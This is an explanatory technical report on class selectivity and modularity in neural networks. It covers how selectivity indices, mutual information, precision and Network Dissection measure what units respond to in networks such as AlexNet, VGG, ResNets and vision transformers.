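# Modularity and class-selective units across neural network architectures

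## Units, network designs and the question of specialisation

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar parts called units. Training adjusts the numbers inside the units until the output is right on most examples, and nobody assigns a function to any particular unit. Researchers who record from trained networks often find units that respond mainly to one class of input, such as dogs. A unit's preference for one class is its class selectivity. Researchers also find groups of units whose removal damages one ability and leaves others intact. A network is modular when separate groups of units serve separate functions. A pattern found in one network design may not appear in another.

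### One image through a small classifier

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. The Stanford CS231n course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* describe a small one for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The input is a 32 × 32 × 3 block of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of each pixel.

The first layer has 12 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 pixels by 5 pixels by 3 colours, which makes 75 weights plus one constant, the bias. Place the filter over a patch of the image, multiply each weight by the number beneath it, and add up the products and the bias. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. A rectifier (ReLU) then turns any negative sum into zero, so the activation for a patch *x* is

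$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$

Sliding the filter across the image gives one activation per position. With a border of zeros around the image, these activations form a 32 × 32 map, called a channel. Twelve filters produce twelve channels. A pooling step then shrinks each map to 16 × 16, typically by keeping the largest activation in each 2 × 2 square. Finally, a fully connected layer computes ten weighted sums, each over all 16 × 16 × 12 numbers. These sums are the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

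A layer computes a set of weighted sums, usually followed by a rectifier. Larger classifiers stack many layers, and a filter in a later layer spans every channel of the layer below, so it can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) show first-layer filters that match oriented edges and opposing colours, and deeper filters that match larger structures such as eyes and letters.

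### What counts as a unit

In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel. Stanford's CS231n course instead calls each position in a channel's map a "neuron". By that count, the first layer of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons but only 96 units. The channel is the better choice for studying specialisation because all 3,025 positions in a map share the same weights. They respond to the same pattern in different places, so if one position is selective for dogs, they all are.

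A fully connected layer has no feature maps, so each hidden neuron is a unit. Output neurons don't count here because the designers assign each one a class to prefer. AlexNet, for example, has 1,000 output neurons, one per class. The question is whether units in the hidden layers specialise without being designed to.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, split their input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Between them sit multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are small fully connected networks that process each token separately. This report follows *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) in defining neurons as the hidden units of these MLP layers. Each neuron computes an activation from the token's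 list, multiplies a fixed vector by that activation, and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A transformer unit can therefore be described both by the inputs that activate it and by the vector it adds. Like a convolutional channel, it applies the same weights at every position.

### The designs

A plain network is a single chain of layers, so whatever a later layer receives about the image has come through every layer before it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described one such network, AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, and a final layer that scores the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described VGG,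 a deeper chain with smaller filters, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. They used 3 × 3 filters almost throughout, widened the layers from 64 to 512 channels, and varied the depth from 11 to 19 layers. Error fell as depth grew and levelled off at 19 layers.

Inception networks are built from modules that split the path into parallel branches. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, used these modules to build the 22-layer GoogLeNet, which has about a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), three branches apply filters of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, and a fourth applies pooling. The module concatenates their output channels, so every unit belongs to one identifiable branch. In GoogLeNet's first module, the four branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, for a total of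 256.

ResNets add skip connections, links that carry a layer's input past the layer. If a block of layers computes *F(x)* from its input *x*, its output is

$y = F(x) + x$

with the addition done channel by channel. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the design because very deep plain networks trained badly. A 34-layer plain network ought to do at least as well as an 18-layer one, since the extra layers could simply copy their input. In practice its ImageNet error was higher, 28.54% against 27.94%, and its training error was higher too, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. With skip connections the 34-layer version reached 25.03%. The plain and residual versions had the same number of parameters, so the pair is a ready-made controlled comparison for anyone studying what the connections do. Note what the formula implies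 for experiments: switching off a channel of *F(x)* deletes the block's contribution to that channel, but *x* still gets through.

DenseNets also have skip connections, but they concatenate channels instead of adding them. In *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), each layer within a block receives the channels of all earlier layers and appends a few of its own. If a block starts with 16 channels and each layer appends 12, the tenth layer receives 16 + 9 × 12 = 124 channels. Each DenseNet channel keeps the value that one layer gave it throughout the block, whereas a ResNet channel is a running total to which many layers contribute.

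Transformers use ResNet-style skip connections, with attention and MLP layers both adding their output to the residual stream. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have taken over since. Most of the classic experiments on class-selective units therefore studied designs that are no longer the leading ones, which is one reason to ask how far their results apply to newer designs.

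### Two questions, not one

Experimenters record a unit's activations to test whether it prefers one class. To test whether a set of units serves one function, they switch the units off, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. This is called a lesion or ablation. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, in which removing one group of units harms the first task but not the second, and removing another group does the reverse.

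A toy case shows how the answers come apart. Take pictures of a cat or a dog, on the left or on the right, all four combinations equally common. The network has two tasks, to name the animal and to locate it. One hidden layer of four units carries all the information, and it could do so in either of these ways:

| Picture | Active units in the selective layer | Active units in the modular layer |
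|---|---|---|
| Cat, left | 1 | 3, plus both or neither of 1 and 2 |
| Cat, right | 2 | 4, plus both or neither of 1 and 2 |
| Dog, left | 3 | 3, plus exactly one of 1 and 2 |
| Dog, right | 4 | 4, plus exactly one of 1 and 2 |

Each unit in the selective layer responds to only one class, but no lesion to the layer impairs naming or locating alone. Switching off unit 1, for example, removes the layer's response to every cat on the left, so the later layers receive neither the animal's name nor its position. Switching off any other unit or group of units has the same effect for the classes it responds to.

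The modular layer can show a clean double dissociation even though none of its units is class-selective. If cats activate both units 1 and 2 or neither, equally often, and dogs activate exactly one of them, each equally often, then each unit is active for half the cats and half the dogs. A later layer can easily name the animal from whether the two units agree. Switching off both units reduces naming to chance but leaves locating perfect, and switching off units 3 and 4 has the reverse effect.

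If the experimenter had chosen "recognise cats" and "recognise dogs" as the two functions, the selective layer would have counted as modular, with units 1 and 2 serving cats and units 3 and 4 serving dogs. Because the result depends on the choice of functions, a claim that a network is modular means little unless those functions are stated.

### Where the questions come from

Neuroscientists have argued about modularity and selective units for decades. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge in one small part of the visual field. An edge is these cells' preferred stimulus, the input they respond to most strongly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes how cells further along the visual pathway prefer more complex things, up to "concept cells" that respond to one particular object almost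 regardless of how it looks.

On the localist view, some single neurons stand for whole objects. The extreme version is the "grandmother cell", which would respond to your grandmother and nothing else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, apply a strict standard to artificial units, under which every image of a class must activate the unit more than any image outside the class. On the distributed view, an object's identity lies in a pattern across many neurons, each of which takes part in many patterns.

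The views can mix in face processing, where a region can specialise in faces even though its units do not specialise in individuals. Human and monkey brains both have patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. *A specialized face-processing network* (2015) describes a computer model of the monkey patches in which each unit helps to encode many different people, and no single unit is enough to identify someone.

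Evidence about function came first from brain damage. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could no longer speak but still understood speech. Carl Wernicke's patients produced jumbled speech and could not understand what was said to them. Post-mortems found the damage in different areas. Language in the brain has since proved more complicated, but the pair remains the textbook example of a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. One half of such a pair is weak evidence, because a damaged brain may fail a task only because that task is harder. Finding the reverse pattern in another patient rules out this explanation.

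Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard in neuroscience but note that researchers often settle for selectivity instead. Researchers do this partly because silencing a single neuron in a living brain is difficult. In an artificial network, they can record every unit and switch off any of them.

According to *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), researchers generally assumed that artificial networks learn distributed codes, so for a long time they rarely tested whether single units were interpretable. The paper also notes that a biological neuron uses energy when it fires, so a selective one is usually silent until its preferred input appears. Artificial units have no such constraint, and some are "selectively off", active for every class except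 one.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units fit neither description neatly. A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units by letting features share units. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles, and each feature could use one of those. Features that share units interfere with each other, but *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that the loss is small if each feature is rarely active.

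Researchers now disagree about superposition. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the confusing units of early image models mainly to flaws in their architecture and to weak tools for studying them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP units.

Neither side of that dispute settles whether a network is modular. Saha and colleagues distinguish the question of superposition, whether features share a limited set of dimensions, from the question of modularity, whether one computation can fail while another survives. Their thought experiment starts with two functions in separate groups of units and then rotates the whole space of activations. Every unit now carries a bit of both functions, so removing units one at a time harms both. But the two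 functions still occupy separate sets of directions, or subspaces, so removing one subspace instead of a group of units restores the double dissociation.

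## Measuring how class-selective a unit is

A claim that one unit prefers dogs more strongly than another needs a number behind it. The usual one is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from measures that neuroscientists use on single cells:

$\text{index} = \dfrac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$

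Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its mean activation across all other classes. If a unit averages 2.0 for dogs and 0.5 for every other class, it scores (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A score of *s* means the top class activates the unit (1 + *s*) / (1 − *s*) times as strongly as the other classes do on average, which is 4 times for a score of 0.6 and 19 times for 0.9.

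A convolutional channel produces one activation per position, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, first average the channel's rectified activations over all positions in each image, then average the results over all the test images in each class. They leave out the output layer. A unit that never activates scores 0.

The index is a ratio, so a high score doesn't imply a strong response. A unit with means of 0.02 and 0.005 also scores 0.6. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020) found that in small image classifiers, the units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on images of that class.

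The index also assumes that activations are never negative. Means of 0.5 and −0.4 would give a score of 9. This matters for transformers, many of which replace the rectifier with GELU, a smoother function that can output small negative numbers. *Feature contamination* (2024) handles this by using absolute values in the denominator. It also compares the top class with the mean of all classes, including the top one, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original index.

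### Hard cases for the index

Suppose a network has ten classes and one of its units has class means of 2.0, 1.9 and eight zeros. The nine lower means average 0.21, so the unit scores 0.81, even though it responds almost equally to two classes. The problem gets worse with more classes. With 1,000 classes, a unit with means of 2.0, 1.9 and 998 zeros would score 0.998.

A unit can also score 1 by responding weakly to a single image. If every other activation is zero, $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is zero and the size of $\mu_{\max}$ doesn't affect the score. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit that responds only to ten cat pictures, which scores 1 even though it fails to respond to nearly all the cat pictures.

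Errors in the other direction are just as easy to construct. Gale and colleagues describe a unit that responds strongly to every class, but always slightly more to one. All its most activating images come from that class, yet it scores 0.06. A "selectively off" unit, active for nine classes out of ten, gets about the same score, although its inactivity identifies the tenth class perfectly.

Averaging over positions can hide a preference too. Suppose a channel has 100 positions and its activation is 5.0 wherever there is a dog's nose and 0.1 everywhere else. Its average activation is 0.149 for a picture with a nose at one position and 0.1 for a picture without one, so the score is only 0.2.

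A unit's selectivity score should be compared with the score expected by chance, which is above 0. Even if a unit responded at random, one class would have the highest mean response by luck. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), which adapts the index to units that prefer a certain range of distances, calculates this chance score and uses it as the baseline.

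### Rival measures

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, in bits. Morcos and colleagues used it as a check on their index, because a unit with a little information about every class has a low index. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, added a third measure, Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity. For each class *y*, they compare the distribution of the unit's activation *T* on images of that class with its distribution on all images, and keep the largest difference:

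$\max_y \; D_{KL}\big(P(T \mid y)\;\|\;P(T)\big)$

They mostly recorded only whether a unit was active or silent. The table shows the three measures for simple units of this kind in a network with ten equally common classes.

| The unit is active for | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1.00 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Two classes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
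| Five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine classes | 0.06 | 0.47 | 3.32 |

Mutual information is highest, at 1 bit, for a unit that splits the classes in half, which is the least like a detector of any one class. With 1,000 classes, a perfect one-class unit would carry only about 0.01 bits. KL selectivity is high for any unit that separates one class from the rest, whether the unit is active only for that class or silent only for that class.

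The choice of measure can change the conclusion of an experiment. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, lowered units' selectivity index but raised their mutual information with class.

Some newer work reports two numbers per unit. *ConceptTracer* (2026) defines saliency as the mutual information between a unit and a concept, and selectivity as that concept's share of the unit's total mutual information across all the concepts tested. This share tends to be higher when fewer concepts are tested. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own version, and calculates what both numbers would be by chance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model instead of class labels to judge whether the images that activate a unit most share one visual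 feature.

Precision also relies on the most activating images. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes learn units that detect objects. They showed people the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked what the images had in common. They counted the unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the images showed the same thing, such as a lamp. Precision depends only on those 60 images, so a unit can have perfect precision while missing most lamps.

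Signal-detection measures cover the unit's whole range of activations. The experimenter picks a class and an activation threshold, then calculates the hit rate (the share of images in the class that activate the unit above the threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other images that do). The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is called informedness, and the unit's score is its highest informedness across all classes and thresholds. Of all these measures, this one comes closest to testing whether the unit could work as a class detector.

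### The same units under different measures

Gale and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet. They fed it about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected hidden layer (fc6), and 2,239 in the second (fc7). None of these units met their strict localist standard.

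In fc7, 1,487 units scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index, but only 14 did on precision. The next table lists the highest-scoring units in each layer, with precision calculated over the top 100 images.

| Unit | Why it is listed | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5.78 | Highest index in conv5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| fc6.582 | Highest index in fc6 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc7.31 | Highest index in fc7 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
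| conv5.0 | Highest precision in conv5 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6.1199 | Highest precision in fc6 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 | Highest precision in fc7 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Across all the units, the index and precision had a correlation of 0.38. The correlation between the index and maximum informedness was only 0.14.

Of the 60 images that most activated unit fc6.1199, 59 were monarch butterflies, so the unit looks like a monarch detector. But the network had correctly classified 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold set at the top 60 images catches only 5% of the monarchs, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. The unit's maximum informedness was 0.82, and according to Gale and colleagues, more than 99% of the images above the threshold that gives this maximum were not monarchs.

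That last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images. A threshold that passed 90% of monarchs and 8% of everything else would also have an informedness of 0.82, yet let through about 50 other images for each monarch. The unit clearly carries information about monarchs, but it couldn't identify one by itself. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to an unknown feature more common in monarchs than in other classes.

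The two-class problem also occurred in practice. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was the orangutan. Small gaps like this were typical of fc7, where the index averaged 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. So in a network with 1,000 classes, a high index mostly shows that a unit has low activation for most images, and is weak evidence that it prefers a single class.

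Newer networks gave similar results. Gale and colleagues tested units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that the labelling method Network Dissection had marked as bus detectors. Nearly all the bus pictures activated these units, which responded much more strongly on average to buses than to other images. But for each unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly did not show buses.

Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had earlier found many units that pass the localist test in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The units appeared when the network had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when it learned words individually. Those networks were far smaller than AlexNet, so the difference in results could be due to size as well as task.

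### Classes and features

A class is a label that the network's designers chose. A feature is any property of the image, such as an orientation, a colour or an object part, and a unit can be highly selective for a feature without preferring a class. Images of almost every class contain vertical edges, so a unit that responds only to vertical edges would have a class index near 0. A unit that responds only to wheels is just as specialised, but if wheels appear in 20 vehicle classes out of 1,000 and the unit responds equally to all 20, its class index is 0.96. Morcos and colleagues did not measure feature selectivity, and they caution that their findings about class selectivity may not apply to it.

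Features need measures of their own. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed vision transformers striped patterns at 36 angles and computed an orientation selectivity index:

$\text{OSI} = \dfrac{\left|\sum_k r(\theta_k)\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r(\theta_k)}$

Here $r(\theta_k)$ is the unit's response to stripes at angle $\theta_k$, minus its lowest response at any angle. The index treats each response as an arrow whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the angle, because stripes at 0° and 180° look the same. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally at every angle, since the arrows cancel, and 1 if it responds at only one angle. Mohan and colleagues counted a unit as selective only if its index was higher than nearly all the values they got after shuffling the angle labels.

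In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) measured a unit's colour selectivity by averaging the image patches that activated it most and calculating how far the colours of the average departed from grey. They found units that combine colour with shape, including one selective for red mushrooms. They also devised a class index based on how many classes appear among a unit's top 100 images.

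### How selectivity changes with depth

Rafegas and colleagues applied both measures to VGG-M, a plain network with five convolutional layers. About 40% of units were colour-selective in the first layer, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. Class selectivity instead increased with depth. It was almost absent in the first two layers, about 5% of units in the third were quite class-selective, and more than half of those in the fifth had fewer than 40 classes among their top 100 images.

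Other plain networks show the same rise in class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues found it in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In AlexNet, Gale and colleagues' average index rose from 0.49 in conv5 to 0.84 in fc6, then barely changed in fc7. The jump coincides with the switch from convolutional to fully connected layers, so depth may not be the only cause.

In fully connected networks, how selectivity changes with depth depends on the data. Amjad and colleagues found that mutual information and KL selectivity rose clearly with depth on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 there was only a small rise from the second hidden layer to the fourth, which they attribute to many inactive or uninformative units. Because typical scores differ so much between layers, they advise against comparing units from different layers.

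Morcos and colleagues found that the index also increased with depth in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, so skip connections do not remove the trend. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) divides a ResNet-50 into four successive stages. Selectivity peaked early in training and then fell in the first three stages, but stayed high in the last.

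The evidence on vision transformers is more about features and concepts than the class index. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled units with concepts and found the same order across the layers of a ResNet-50 and several vision transformers: colours first, then textures, then objects. In the middle layers, the ResNet had more units for textures and patterns, while the transformers had more for objects.

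Mohan and colleagues found orientation selectivity concentrated in the early layers of vision transformers, but how deep it extended depended on the training method. It extended deepest in networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image (MAE) and dropped off earliest in AIMv2, a family trained to predict an image piece by piece. Most of the units counted were features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, extracted from the transformer's activations, rather than MLP neurons.

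Few papers report the average index for different designs on the same data. Leavitt and Morcos do so for CIFAR-10, where units averaged 0.35 in a plain VGG16 and 0.22 in a ResNet20. The class that most activated a typical unit did so about twice as strongly as the other classes in VGG16, and about one and a half times as strongly in ResNet20. Skip connections might explain the gap, but the two networks also differed in width and learning rate.

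## Seeing what a unit responds to

The class selectivity index and alternative measures only compare classes chosen in advance, so they can't show that a unit responds to fur or the colour red. To find this out, researchers examine the inputs that strongly activate the unit and look for what they have in common.

### Real images

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's highest activation in each, and sort the photographs by that number. Each position in a channel's map depends on only part of the image, so the researcher can also crop each photograph to the patch that produced the highest activation. People then try to describe the top patches in a short phrase.

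In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) report that raters agreed on a description for 882 of the 1,376 units in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In an extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sort these units by the kind of thing the raters described.

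| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures make up nearly all of the first layer's interpretable units, while objects make up more than half of the fifth layer's. The human labels call for some caution. Two first-layer units were labelled as responding to objects, which is implausible because a first-layer filter covers only 11 × 11 pixels. When a second group of raters checked the descriptions, they accepted 91% for conv5 but only 76% for conv2.

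### Synthesised images

Activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation, builds an image from scratch to excite the unit as much as possible. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, the aim is to find

$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$

The regulariser $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, for example when neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The search is a loop called gradient ascent:

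1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much a small increase would raise or lower the quantity in brackets.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises it: $x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x [\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically a few hundred times.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Only the image changes.

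The preferred input of a first-layer unit can be calculated without an optimization loop. When the unit's activation is above zero, it equals $w \cdot x + b$. If the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, the gradient is $w - 2\lambda x$, which is zero at $x^* = w / 2\lambda$. The preferred input is therefore a scaled copy of the filter. The penalty matters because the pixel values grow without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero.

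Deeper units have no such formula, and changing their input pixel by pixel often produces noise that nobody can interpret. Gale and colleagues avoided this by using a second network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. They made 100 pictures per unit, running 200 steps of gradient ascent on the list instead of the pixels, with small extra terms that rewarded realism and variety. An earlier picture of the same type, made for a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer, looks like a lighthouse.

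Synthesised images make it easier than photographs do to tell which features excite a unit. A photograph of a cat's face also shows fur, whiskers and often furniture, and any of them might be exciting the unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that everything in a synthesised image is there because it made the unit fire more. Researchers still need photographs to find out whether the unit also responds to something quite different.

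### Overlap with labelled concepts

With both methods, a person has to name what the images share, which is slow and somewhat subjective. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to do the naming automatically. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The method has four steps.

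1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's active region, *M*.
4. Compare *M* with the pixels *L* that carry each concept's label, adding up over all the relevant images:

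$\text{IoU} = \dfrac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a unit's active region covers 5,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 15,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both. The union is 5,000 + 15,000 − 2,000 = 18,000, so the unit's IoU for lamps is 2,000 / 18,000, or about 0.11. The unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

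A threshold of 0.04 is low. If the active region and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, an overlap of only 8% of the active region reaches it. That overlap is about 15 times what chance would produce, but it leaves 92% of the active region outside the concept. The score is also biased against concepts that cover large areas. If sky fills 20% of the pixels, a unit whose active region covers 0.5% of the pixels, all within the sky, scores only 0.025. When Network Dissection labels a unit a "bus detector", the label means that buses are the best match on the list. Such a unit can still respond strongly to many images without buses, as Gale and colleagues found.

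Human raters broadly agreed with the automatic labels in deep layers but often rejected them in shallow ones. Among the AlexNet units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in conv5 and 37% in conv1. For one conv4 unit, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines", although both fit the same pictures.

### What the method found in different networks

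*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, again trained on scenes. This version replaced the hand-marked pixels with the output of a segmentation network, tested 1,825 concepts, and widened the active region to the top 1% of activations. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of distinct concepts, and several units often match the same one. Units two layers earlier matched far fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25).

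Bau and colleagues' best example is unit 150, which matches airplanes with an overlap score (IoU) of 9.0%. The network had learned to recognise airfields and hangars without any labels for airplanes. They then tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, so the unit carries a lot of information about airplanes despite its low IoU.

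Image generators contain such units too. Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to produce pictures of kitchens, comparing the region where each unit was active with the objects in the finished picture. In the layer with the widest range of objects and parts, 19 of the 512 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. This layer is in the middle of the generator, whereas most object units in the classifier are near the end.

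The 2017 paper also ranks architectures by how many distinct concepts the units of the last convolutional layer match. ResNet-152 came first, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added a DenseNet in the extended version and again found that the amount of interpretable structure varied widely between architectures. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units, but GoogLeNet ranks below VGG-16 despite having more layers, so depth can't be the whole explanation. ResNet-152 also has skip connections and a much wider final layer, with 2,048 channels to AlexNet's 256, so the ranking doesn't isolate any one cause.

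One of their experiments roughly isolates the effect of size. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and retrained the network on scenes. Accuracy barely changed, but the units matched many more concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new ones. A larger layer can therefore match more concepts, up to a point, but its typical unit isn't necessarily easier to understand, because most of its units may still match nothing.

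Nick Cammarata's October 2026 work examines the typical unit. He judges 99–100% of last-layer units easy to interpret in an image network with modern architectural improvements, compared with almost none in the original InceptionV1, which had the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had a single unit for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for particular cars. He credits the newer design with making units more readable and says that larger size mainly makes them more specific. He asks only whether a unit has a clear explanation, a looser standard than an overlap score, so his percentages aren't comparable with Bau and colleagues' counts.

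Bau and colleagues tested whether random mixtures of units look as meaningful as the units themselves, as some researchers had suspected. They rotated the activations of AlexNet's conv5, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts matched by single units fell by 80%. The network lost no accuracy, because a later layer can undo the rotation exactly. Training had evidently lined up many concepts with single units, although the network could have worked just as well without this.

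### From "these images excite it" to "it detects this"

Suppose the 15 photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show airplanes. To conclude that the unit detects airplanes, we also need evidence that it responds to the airplane, rather than to the sky behind it or the shape of its wings, and that it responds to little else. Each of the three methods can fail to provide evidence for one or both of these claims.

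A unit's top images cover only the extreme end of its range, which is why AlexNet's monarch unit looked like a much better detector than it was. Looking at images from every level of activation avoids this problem. Olah and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 units that seem to detect curves at a particular angle. Images that activated these units moderately mostly showed imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle, as we would expect from a real curve detector. If those images had shown dog ears instead, the top images would have been misleading.

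Network Dissection can only label units with concepts included in its dataset, Broden. Broden has 11 colours and 584 objects but no category for geometric shapes, so a perfect curve detector would score badly or be labelled as some curved object. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will not score well.

A subtler problem is that gradient ascent follows whatever raises the activation, which may produce an image unlike anything the unit normally receives. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of Cammarata's essay, describes one case. Researchers took some units in InceptionV1 for dog units because their synthesised images were full of dogs. Cammarata now thinks they detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, and he argues that the search got stuck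 on dog imagery.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) measured how differently a network processes synthesised and natural images. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because it is known what each one should respond to; the cat unit, for example, should respond to cats. For each layer, they used a rank correlation to compare the activations caused by a synthesised cat image with those caused by real cat photographs. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

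Through the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat had about as much in common with real cats as photographs of flowers or pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthesised image can have odd colours and still show a cat. A difference in the middle layers is a more serious problem, because their units supposedly respond to object parts, and a good picture of a cat should contain a cat's parts.

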